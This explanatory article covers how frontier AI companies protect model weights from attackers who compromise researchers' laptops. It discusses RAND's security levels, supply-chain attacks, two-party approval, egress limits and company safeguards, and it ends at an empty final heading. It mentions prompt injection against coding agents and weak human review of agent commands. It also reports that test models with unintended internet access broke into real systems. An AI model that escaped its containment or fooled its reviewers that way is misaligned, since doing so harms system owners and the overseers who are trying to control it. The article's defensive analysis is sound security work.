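# Researcher workstations and the security of frontier AI companies

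## What a researcher's computer can reach at an AI company

A researcher workstation is the laptop or desktop computer that a researcher or engineer at an AI company uses for work. Security staff call such a machine an endpoint. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, do the heavy computing in data centers, where staff control clusters of specialized chips over a network. Servers in those clusters store the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and the accompanying code can run the model, so companies guard the clusters closely. The workstation runs everyday programs such as a browser, a chat program and a code editor, along with a good deal of software written by strangers, but it also holds the logins that open the guarded part of the network.

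It is debatable how much the security of frontier AI depends on these machines. An attacker who takes over a laptop might be close to obtaining the model weights, or might find that they can't be copied from the server that holds them. Bribing someone might also work better than attacking the laptop. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, which describes how someone might steal a model and what it would take to stop them.

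### A working day

A researcher signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, often a small hardware key. The company's identity service then sends back a token, a piece of data that the laptop presents so that the researcher need not log in again at every step. Passwords, keys and tokens are all credentials, which let whoever holds them act as the person or program they belong to. The laptop reaches the research systems through a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's private network. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes this kind of arrangement, with an identity service that runs extra checks on risky sessions and flags unusual logins. The laptop stores the token, while the list of accounts and the rules for what each may do stay on the servers.

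Next the researcher downloads a working copy of the code from a repository on a server, which holds the master copy. A former OpenAI employee, quoted on Willison's weblog (2025), said that most of the company's code is Python in one giant repository, so a working copy there could contain a lot. The copy remains on the laptop's disk until someone deletes it. When the researcher sends changes back to the repository, the company can require another person to review them. OpenAI requires several people to approve new infrastructure code before it reaches the branch that the company deploys.

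Researchers also install libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that save them from writing, say, a plotting tool. A package manager downloads each library from a public registry, together with everything it depends on. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a guide for AI safety researchers, covers a Python package manager along with the rest of the usual equipment: a terminal, a code editor, AI coding tools, and remote machines for heavy jobs. A library on the laptop normally runs with the researcher's own permissions, so it can read most of what the researcher can, including tokens. The same library often goes up to the cluster with the job. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", citing its sprawling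 dependencies and documentation that warns against using some of it in a secure environment.

To start a job on the cluster, a researcher's laptop sends only instructions, some code and a credential. The cluster's scheduler finds free machines, which load the weights and data from storage and run for hours or weeks. The weights do not need to pass through the laptop. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, access to storage that contains weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set time, and the research network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since strengthened isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, reduced standing privileges, and added network controls designed to prevent one compromised job from reaching the internet or other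 internal networks by itself. Even with these controls, the laptop holds a credential that can start jobs.

Results come back as graphs, logs and samples of the model's output, usually in a browser. The underlying files can stay on the server, but whatever the page displays has reached the laptop, and that can be sensitive in itself. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher there, built a web page for exploring a large training dataset down to the raw records. The page made a pattern in the data obvious, and the team used it to develop new training techniques. The company would not publish the pattern.

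Coding agents now do part of this work. These AI systems read files, run commands and change code on a user's behalf, on the laptop or a remote machine, with whatever access the user has given them. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck, who described having the company's agent, Codex, search Slack channels for relevant discussions, fetch experimental code from them and set up the experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents also read text from outsiders, who can plant instructions in it in the hope that the agent will follow them, a technique called prompt injection.

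### What an attacker could steal or spoil

Companies protect the weights most heavily because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while having a finished model process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) costs less than half a cent. A thief pays only to run the model. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo added that the thief also escapes the company's monitoring and can train away the model's built-in refusals. The weights' size offers some protection, since a frontier model takes up terabytes, and that much data is slow to move and hard to move unnoticed.

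Source code is far smaller, and a working copy is already on the laptop. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, are harder to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) places them in developers' hard drives, documents, messages and heads. The value of a credential depends on what it gives access to. A company uses one kind, a signing certificate, to mark software as its own, and customers' computers accept the software because of that mark. The certificate would normally be kept with the build pipeline rather than on a researcher's laptop. The pipeline is the automated service that takes approved code, tests it, assembles it into a finished program, signs it and releases it. It needs powerful credentials to do this unattended, so OpenAI restricts who may create or trigger pipelines for its research infrastructure.

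An attacker can steal the assets within a workstation's reach by copying them, or sabotage them, for example by altering training code or slipping a hidden function into a release. Theft and sabotage need different access, so an attacker on a workstation that cannot read any model weights may still be able to propose a code change or launch a training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* covers only theft and excludes the poisoning of training data, so a company's place on RAND's scale is weak evidence of its resistance to sabotage, even though some of the measures, such as regularly checking running software against a trusted copy, help with both.

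A software supply-chain attack can serve either purpose. The attacker tampers with software that the target trusts and installs, such as a library, an editor extension or an update. A single compromise then reaches everyone who installs the tampered version. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, about 18,000 organizations downloaded a compromised update, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. Researchers are exposed to this kind of attack when they install libraries, which they do routinely. The company that publishes the software is exposed through its build pipeline, because code that an attacker inserts there is released under the company's own signature.

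### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND based its 2024 framework on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could help someone steal model weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to supply-chain attacks, bribery and armed break-ins. Several of them apply to a laptop, which can run outdated software, expose credentials, receive tampered code or be stolen from a hotel room, but the framework does not list workstations as a separate vector.

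The framework grades attackers by the people, time and money behind one operation, and matches each grade with a security level that includes the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | One demand on software or staff machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Updates normally within two weeks |
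| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security updates within seven days; encrypted disks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Critical updates within two days; an inventory of all installed software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Strict allowlisting, so that only approved software runs |
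| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

RAND's definitions of its security levels become more tentative toward the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

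The important changes for workstations come at SL2 and SL3. At SL1, some copies of the weights may sit outside the data center. SL2 restricts them to servers and explicitly excludes laptops. SL3 denies even authorized researchers direct read access. They may instead work through narrow, vetted services, on a network with no outside connections, or on a server with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave. One of RAND's example limits is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises dividing such figures by ten or more, because a compressed or partial copy could still be useful to a thief.

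RAND designed much of SL3 to guard against disloyal employees, but notes that the same measures work against an outsider who has taken over an employee's device, since the two look much alike to the server. The measures are strict because a company can't count on every insider. By Nevo's arithmetic, if 50 people can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure of each, the chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 to the 50th power, a little over a third. It isn't clear how many companies had reached SL3 when RAND was writing. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, fail the SL3 test because they give full access to the weights.

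All of this rests on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued heatedly over egress limits, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and costly. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a certification scheme.

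### Two meanings of "weakest link"

People who call the workstation the weakest link can mean that it is the most likely place for an attacker to get a first foothold in the company, or that it lies on the easiest complete route from a first foothold to obtaining a usable copy of the weights. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other.

A little notation helps. Suppose a route to the weights has *n* steps, and *p*₁ is the chance of succeeding at the first, *p*₂ the chance of succeeding at the second given the first, and so on. The chance of completing the route is

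P(route) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The likeliest way in is the starting point with the highest *p*₁. The easiest complete route is the one with the highest product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of taking over some researcher's laptop, and from there a 1 percent chance of getting the weights out. This route would succeed 0.3 percent of the time. Suppose also that there is a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. The attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding and entering the server, and then a 50 percent chance of copying the weights, so this route would succeed 1 percent of the time. The attacker is fifteen times more likely to get into a laptop than the server, but more likely to steal the weights through the server. If researchers could read the weights directly from their machines, and this raised the 1 percent chance to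 20 percent, the laptop route would succeed 6 percent of the time. The laptop would then be both the more likely way in and the more likely route to theft.

RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector is against a company with only SL1 defenses. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained, but running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. A high score for stolen credentials therefore means that taking a useful step with them is easy at an average tech company. It doesn't measure the odds of stealing the weights from a well-defended lab. RAND also notes that distinct kinds of attack can each lead to the weights independently, so a less secure spare copy undoes otherwise thorough protection.

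How much work remains for an attacker who has compromised a researcher's laptop also depends on the asset they want. Source code in a working copy on the laptop's disk takes little further work to steal. Most of the difficulty of stealing weights behind an SL3 interface comes after the laptop is compromised, and a company can add to that difficulty without changing the laptop.

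## The case that workstations are the weakest link

Researchers install a great deal of software that nobody at their company wrote, on machines that hold working credentials. A large company has thousands of these machines and has to protect all of them, because an attacker may need only one. Different people have made different parts of the argument that workstations are the weakest link, usually while making a broader point about defending AI companies against foreign intelligence services. Together, these parts make a strong case that attackers will get in somewhere, but a much weaker case that they can then reach the model weights.

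### Too much software to check

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies on AI, says in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that frontier researchers "depend heavily on insecure open-source software" to work as fast as they do. It reports that attackers have already compromised libraries that leading labs use, and it names coding assistants as another possible way in.

Libraries are only part of what runs on a laptop. The essay *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* gives the examples of a browser plugin that steals a developer's source code and an antivirus program that quietly sends out critical information. Neither is machine learning software, so a company could vet its research code thoroughly and still miss both. The essay also calls human operators "generally the weakest part of a computing system". That is different from saying workstations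 are the weakest link, because an attacker can trick a person whose laptop is secure.

A tampered package can also reach people who never chose it, as a dependency of a library they use. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, described how tampering with LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, exposed organizations that used it only through other software.

A frontier lab's research machines probably run a very large number of software packages, many of them each maintained by one volunteer. The company could write its own replacements, which is one of the options RAND gives for SL5. But a new internal tool would have far fewer users than popular public software to run into its flaws and report them, so an attacker who gets to study it may find more to exploit. The company would also have to hire engineers to write the tools, and any of them could insert malicious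 code. Code review would catch some of that, and AI that finds software flaws should help too.

Gladstone proposes having someone else do the vetting. The US military keeps lists of approved software libraries for systems at various classification levels, and Gladstone would extend these lists to deep-learning libraries and fund the reviewers well enough to keep up with researchers. It justifies the expense by warning that "a single critical breach could cause the project to fail". That project is a hypothetical national effort to build superintelligence, so the warning is about how much would be at stake and isn't evidence that one breach would be enough to rob an AI company today.

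### Working credentials

Malicious software on a laptop can do more damage if the laptop holds credentials for other systems. The most detailed public count of such credentials is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which analyzed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a November 2025 supply-chain attack that collected credentials from the machines it infected. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

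GitGuardian found 33,185 distinct secrets (credentials) on 6,943 compromised machines. About 44 percent of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 405 held more than a hundred. The Hacker News reported that at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, or roughly one for every two machines. The real number may be higher because GitGuardian can't automatically test some kinds of secret. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would usually have left others.

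These numbers are limited evidence about laptops because 59 percent of the machines were servers in build pipelines. GitGuardian presents them as an answer to how many secrets are on a typical developer workstation, but the published counts don't separate the servers from the roughly 2,850 personal machines. The counts also don't show how many of the machines belonged to AI companies or what each secret would have given access to.

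Still, they support the general point that an attacker who gets into a developer's machine has a fair chance of finding something useful. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* says that developer credentials "collapse the distance between initial execution and meaningful access". It also says that most software security teams can monitor their code repositories and build systems better than their developers' laptops. If that holds at AI companies, an intruder on a laptop might go unnoticed for longer than one on a server.

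### The argument from numbers

With enough machines, a small risk on each becomes a large risk overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has *N* = 3,000 workstations and that each has a *p* = 0.1 percent chance of compromise in a year. The chance that every one of them gets through the year safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, so

P(at least one compromise) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

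The company should expect about three compromised machines a year. Halving the risk on every machine would still leave a 78 percent chance of at least one compromise in a given year, and cutting that chance to 5 percent would mean making each machine nearly sixty times safer. This is the best reason to think a company can't keep attackers off its workstations altogether, however good its security team is.

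Theft of the weights needs one more number. Suppose that one compromise in 200 leads to the weights, and call this *q* = 0.5 percent. Then

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N* = 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^3000 ≈ 1.5%

If nothing changed for ten years, this one-year risk would add up to about 14 percent, which is a lot for something as valuable as a frontier model. While the chance of theft is small, it is close to *N* × *p* × *q*, so halving any one of the three roughly halves it. This is not true of the chance of entry. A company that has given up on keeping every laptop clean can therefore still cut the risk of theft a great deal by reducing *q*.

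Both formulas assume that compromises are independent, meaning that the compromise of one laptop doesn't make the compromise of another more likely. Supply-chain attacks break this assumption because researchers on a team tend to install the same libraries. The attacks also cluster in time. The Hacker News' *Developer Workstations Are Now Part of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reported that three separate campaigns hit npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, all widely used sources of ready-made software, within 48 hours. All three tried to steal credentials from developers' machines and build pipelines.

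Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many components fail at once. A usual defense is to mix products from different suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for meeting RAND's highest security level, requires this for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Mixing products would be harder for researchers, who need compatible software to run each other's code.

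The average risk per machine could still be 0.1 percent if it all came from one kind of correlated event, a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that hits 300 machines together. The effect of that correlation depends on what "one in 200" means. It could mean that one machine in 200 belongs to someone with unusually good access to the weights, in which case an attacker with 300 machines would have about a four in five chance of holding at least one of these. It could also mean that every machine faces the same barrier, such as the software guarding the weights, and that this barrier has a one in 200 chance of containing a usable flaw, in which case 300 machines would be no more useful to the attacker than one.

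| How compromises happen | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of theft if one machine in 200 has a way to the weights | Chance of theft if all machines face the same barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, 0.1% per machine | 95% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Together, a 1% chance of 300 at once | 1% | 0.8% | 0.005% |

Correlation lowers every figure in the table only because the average risk is held fixed. The average would probably rise, because an attacker who can reach 300 machines with the effort of reaching one has more reason to try. If the mass attack had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, on top of the separate compromises, the 1.5 percent risk of theft would rise to a little over 5 percent. However, somebody is more likely to notice 300 infected machines than one.

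The values of *p* and *q* are hard to estimate. GitGuardian's data can't give a value for *p*, because they cover only machines that attackers had already compromised. The value of *q* depends on how each company guards its servers, and the evidence that it is high comes mostly from insiders' accounts.

### What insiders have said about the rest of the route

The shortest route to the weights would be a copy on the laptop itself. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that developers at AI labs sometimes still stored weights on their own hardware and laptops. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with security staff at the labs and wrote the draft standard, so she is well placed to know. If she is right, *q* is close to one for those machines, and the laptop is the weakest link in both senses.

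But Thiergart made the remark in passing, and she named no company, gave no source and didn't say which models she meant. A small or outdated model on a laptop matters much less than a current frontier model, which would be too large for many laptops. She also expected companies to scale the practice back until weights were only in data centers. Later in the talk, she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some were far behind, though she stressed that this was her own informal view. RAND's SL2 keeps weights off laptops, so her remark probably applies to the companies that were behind, or to models that nobody thought worth guarding.

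Gladstone's accounts are older and broader. For *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a study commissioned by the US State Department, the firm spent thirteen months talking to more than 200 people. Many of them worked for governments, cloud providers and AI safety organizations, and the study describes its sources inside the labs as "formal and informal contacts". Its main finding on security, quoted in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), was that many of the labs' own technical staff privately thought their defenses "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker".

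Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff were "taking their laptops out down the street to the nearest Starbucks" to work. The firm had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider relayed a conversation in which a lab's security official dismissed the idea of Chinese theft on the grounds that no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. If the story is accurate, the official had badly misjudged the threat, since a competent thief would have no reason to publish what they stole.

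It is hard to know how much weight to give these accounts. A laptop in a café is easier to steal or spy on, but Harris didn't say what those laptops could reach. According to The Washington Times, the worry about unsupervised experiments was that people might lose control of the AI, which has little to do with theft. Gladstone withheld the labs' names to protect its sources, so outsiders can't tell whether the stories describe one careless company or several. Google DeepMind responded that it took security seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer the newspaper, and the State Department said the study did not represent the government's view. All of this is also more than two years old.

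Gladstone's 2025 report contains the most serious allegation. An unnamed former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two security flaws at OpenAI. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers without being noticed. The researcher said staff had reported both flaws to security teams and management, who left them open for months. The researcher didn't know whether anyone had ever fixed them.

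If that is accurate, an attacker with almost any employee's login might for a while have been able to reach the weights and take them, and one in 200 would be far too low. But this is one anonymous person's recollection. Both flaws were also in the company's internal systems, so they would have been just as useful to a disloyal employee, and OpenAI could have fixed them without changing any laptops. Other researchers told Gladstone that security at the labs had "improved somewhat" over the previous year, though they still thought it completely inadequate against a state. Companies also have different security goals, so a single value of *q* is unlikely to fit the whole industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security at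 all.

The case is stronger for algorithmic insights, because so many people need them to do their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, which the labs kept on easily hacked online services. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but that the techniques behind the next generation of models already needed protection. He listed recording keystrokes on employees' devices and hiding malicious code in updates to widely used software among the things states have done. But he mostly criticized the labs for gossip at parties, missing background checks and screens visible through office windows, and no change to the laptops would fix the first two. He also guessed that only dozens of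 people at a lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough, so a company could shrink *N* by telling fewer people.

### Locked-down computers and guarded rooms

If ordinary workstations are too exposed, a company could replace them with something more limited. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose two ways to do this, both borrowed from fields such as nuclear energy and intelligence. Their proposals are primarily for outside auditors, who need access to a model's weights to examine it properly, but they also recommend locked-down computers for frontier research in general.

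The milder proposal is a laptop with no USB port, printer connection or external display. Its operating system can only check who the user is and connect to the company's research environment. The user can only view the screen and type, so copying anything large would be slow and error-prone. The company can also watch for unusual behavior and lock the machine remotely.

The stricter option is a secure reading room modeled on SCIFs, the rooms where governments handle secret material. Visitors give up their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, guards stand outside, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. People inside can work freely with the model, but they can't carry data out.

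Volkov and colleagues call their article an opinion piece and leave the costs for later work. Their motivating examples are the leaks of Mistral's and Meta's LLaMA models, which they describe as disclosures by people, so the examples are better evidence for limiting what trusted users can copy than for fearing hacked laptops. The stripped-down laptop would still deal with much of the software problem, because it has no browser plugins, chat programs or downloaded libraries for an attacker to tamper with. But the researcher still needs those libraries and would now run them in the remote environment. A tampered library would then be closer to the weights, and the company would have to contain it with controls on the server.

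The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues applies the reading-room idea to an entire company. Every computer that can reach the protected network would sit in a shielded, windowless room behind interlocking doors, with no wireless devices and at least two authorized people present. The network would have no connection to the internet, so nobody could work on it remotely. The Task Force wants companies to be able to meet this standard by 2028 or 2029, and it published the draft early because such buildings take years to plan.

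Even inside those rooms, the draft doesn't rely on the researchers' computers to keep the weights safe. The weights would stay in separate enclaves that run only tested and signed code and don't allow interactive programming. Researchers could try out less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit outgoing data, even if nobody noticed an attempt to copy a model.

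## The case that weights stay safe when a laptop is compromised

AI companies expect attackers to take over an employee's computer occasionally. The more careful companies put further barriers between that computer and the weights, so that an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop still has most of the work left to do. In the earlier arithmetic, these companies accept that *N* × *p* will never be zero and try to reduce *q*, the chance that one compromised machine leads to the weights.

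Most of what outsiders know about these barriers comes from Anthropic, and the fullest account is its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger protections for models that could do more harm. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it. The security safeguards are meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

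### The laptop as one of six routes

Anthropic considered six attack vectors:

1. Attackers compromise an employee's laptop or phone, for example with a malicious file, a fake login page or plain theft.
2. They tamper with software or tools that the company relies on, or attack its cloud suppliers.
3. They break into an office to steal or bug equipment, or coerce an employee.
4. They attack servers and services that the company runs in the cloud.
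5. Having gained some limited access, they expand it until they can reach sensitive data.
6. They get the data out.

Anthropic puts employee devices first in its list of vectors, though it doesn't say that it ranked the list. The first four vectors are ways in, and an attacker who uses any of them still has to carry out the fifth and sixth. Much of the new security work went into defending against those two. Anthropic's announcement describes more than 100 controls, which cover an attack from the entry point to the final extraction.

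Permissions on the weights and limits on outgoing data work best together if they would fail for different reasons. If the same few administrators can change both, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts may face only one barrier.

### A second person's approval

Two-party control is the main obstacle to the fifth vector. An employee who needs the weights must request them, prove their identity with a physical security key, and give a reason. A second person must approve the request at the time it is made, and the permission expires after a limited period.

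An attacker who has only stolen a password fails at the first step because they don't have the key. Someone with full control of the laptop may get further, but still needs approval from a colleague, who can ask what the access is for. The rule also gives the security team less to watch, because fewer people have access at any moment and each request leaves a record.

The benefit depends heavily on how many people can take part. Suppose that *n* employees can request or approve access, and that each of their accounts has a chance *p* of falling to an attacker in a given year. If one account were enough, the chance that the attacker gets what they need would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they need two, it is

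P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If 50 people are eligible and each has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, requiring a second account cuts the risk from 64 percent to 26 percent, a modest improvement. With 10 people, it cuts the risk from 18 percent to 1.6 percent. A company that introduces two-party control but leaves many people eligible therefore keeps much of the risk.

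This arithmetic favors the defender in two ways. It assumes that accounts are compromised independently, but a tampered library that a whole team installs could compromise several at once. It also assumes that the attacker has to compromise the second person's account, when fooling that person would be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) offers some discouraging evidence about how easily approvers can be fooled, though from another kind of approval. Employees review certain commands before the company's coding agent runs them, and the report says this review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. The likely reason is that almost every command they see is harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so approvers may examine them more carefully, but nobody has published a test of this.

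Approval rules cannot remove all the risk, because some employees need the weights for their work. While an employee's legitimate permission is open, an intruder who controls their computer may be able to do whatever the employee can do. The time limit shortens this period, and what the intruder can achieve during it depends on how much data can leave the system.

### A slow exit

Anthropic describes its egress limits as more unusual and experimental than its other controls. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block outgoing data when the amount looks unusual. Even an intruder who had beaten every other control would still have to move the weights out within these limits.

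The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte would take about 116 days. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February report, and copying three terabytes at this rate would take nearly a year.

A long copying time helps only if somebody notices the theft. If the chance of detection is 5 percent on each day of the theft (also an invented figure), the chance of going unnoticed for *t* days is 0.95^*t*.

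| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 kB per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 116 days | 0.3% |
| A compressed or partial copy of the weights | 100 GB | 12 days | 55% |
| A code repository | 5 GB | 14 hours | 97% |
| A secret key | 1 kB | A hundredth of a second | Nearly 100% |

The second row follows RAND's advice to divide such figures by ten, which changes the result from near-certain failure to slightly better than even odds. So the limit has to be strict enough to stop a thief who doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND's example limit is 900 times slower, and under it even the compressed copy would take nearly 29 years.

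An egress limit does almost nothing to protect the assets in the last two rows. The laptop's working copy of the code and many algorithmic insights are already outside the boundary where the limit applies. A company needs other ways to reduce what a stolen key can open.

Anthropic hasn't said publicly how strict its limit is. In 2025 the company called the controls "preliminary" and said it expected, over time, to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult, which implies it hadn't yet done so. To set any limit, its staff first had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why, and Anthropic says this also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

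The table also depends on the daily chance of detection, and there is some reason to doubt that this is high. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 edition, points out that Anthropic's models had unintended open internet access in 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, models broke into real systems. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after trouble at OpenAI. The fault lay in an outside firm's testing environment, so this is weak evidence about the network that guards the weights, which Anthropic presumably watches more closely. But it does show that a leading lab can fail to notice open internet access for a long time.

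Anthropic has since set a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for signs of attackers and disloyal insiders. If that works, the daily chance of detection could rise well above the 5 percent in the example. At 20 percent, the chance of getting the compressed copy out unnoticed would fall from 55 percent to about 8 percent.

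### What the companies changed in 2026

The February *Risk Report* lists ten controls on the weights. They include two-party control, egress limits and allowlisting on employees' devices. Three of the others deal with the stolen key that an egress limit can't stop:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- The most sensitive systems reject a valid credential if the request comes from outside approved network locations.
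- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working.

Together these should make a credential copied from a laptop nearly useless on the thief's own computer. They do less against an attacker who works through the laptop itself, because it is an approved device in an approved place. But that attacker has to operate on a machine that runs Anthropic's monitoring software, which is riskier than using a stolen key from far away. Anthropic also limits where the weights can go by blocking anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside its perimeter and by separating more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones.

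eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had gone further and reduced standing access, which is permission a person holds all the time, to systems containing weights and customer data. An attacker who takes over a laptop gets its user's standing access immediately, but has to request any other access, and others can see that request. Anthropic also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, so data can leave only if the company has made an exception for it. This is stricter than an egress limit, which lets any data out slowly.

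The strictest version of this design is an air gap, meaning a network with no outside connection. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually need one. In May 2026 its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that the company updates, said that early discussions had left the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much researchers' productivity would suffer, though it had put off the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run trained models into isolated environments "in the near future".

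The roadmap also says that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and that the company must therefore get many small things right. The company aims to finish a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. So even the company with the best-documented barriers doesn't treat them as a reason to neglect other defenses, and it says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

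OpenAI's public statements have moved in the same direction, for a somewhat different reason. After a series of incidents, the company announced that it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, October 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the main safeguards for training in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

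OpenAI wrote these rules to contain a model, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get the weights out. A training cluster with no internet connection can't send them anywhere directly. If the thief is working through a research job, the 35-second stop could also help by limiting how much data leaves after someone raises the alarm. At the hypothetical rate of 100 kilobytes per second, that limit would be 3.5 megabytes. But these protections only cover training. The servers that run a model for customers hold a full copy of its weights, and they need some kind of outbound connection to send its answers.

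Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor login and approval by several people as protections for the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A thief would probably value an unreleased model at least as highly as a released one.

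Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said more about their security aims than about how they would achieve them. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability a model might have. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its riskiest models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed, in its own 2025 framework, to stop a motivated thief without state backing. The three companies may have good barriers that they prefer not to publicize, but none describes a sequence of barriers in nearly as much detail as Anthropic does, so an outsider has little basis for estimating *q* at those companies.

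Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about Anthropic and OpenAI. Nearly everything above is the companies' own description of their defenses, and Anthropic has redacted parts of its reports for safety reasons. The redactions are reasonable, since details like the exact egress limit would be useful to an attacker. But readers have to take the companies' word for the most important numbers, except where outside auditors have examined them. The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission can order an external review of its risk reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

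### Attackers the barriers leave out

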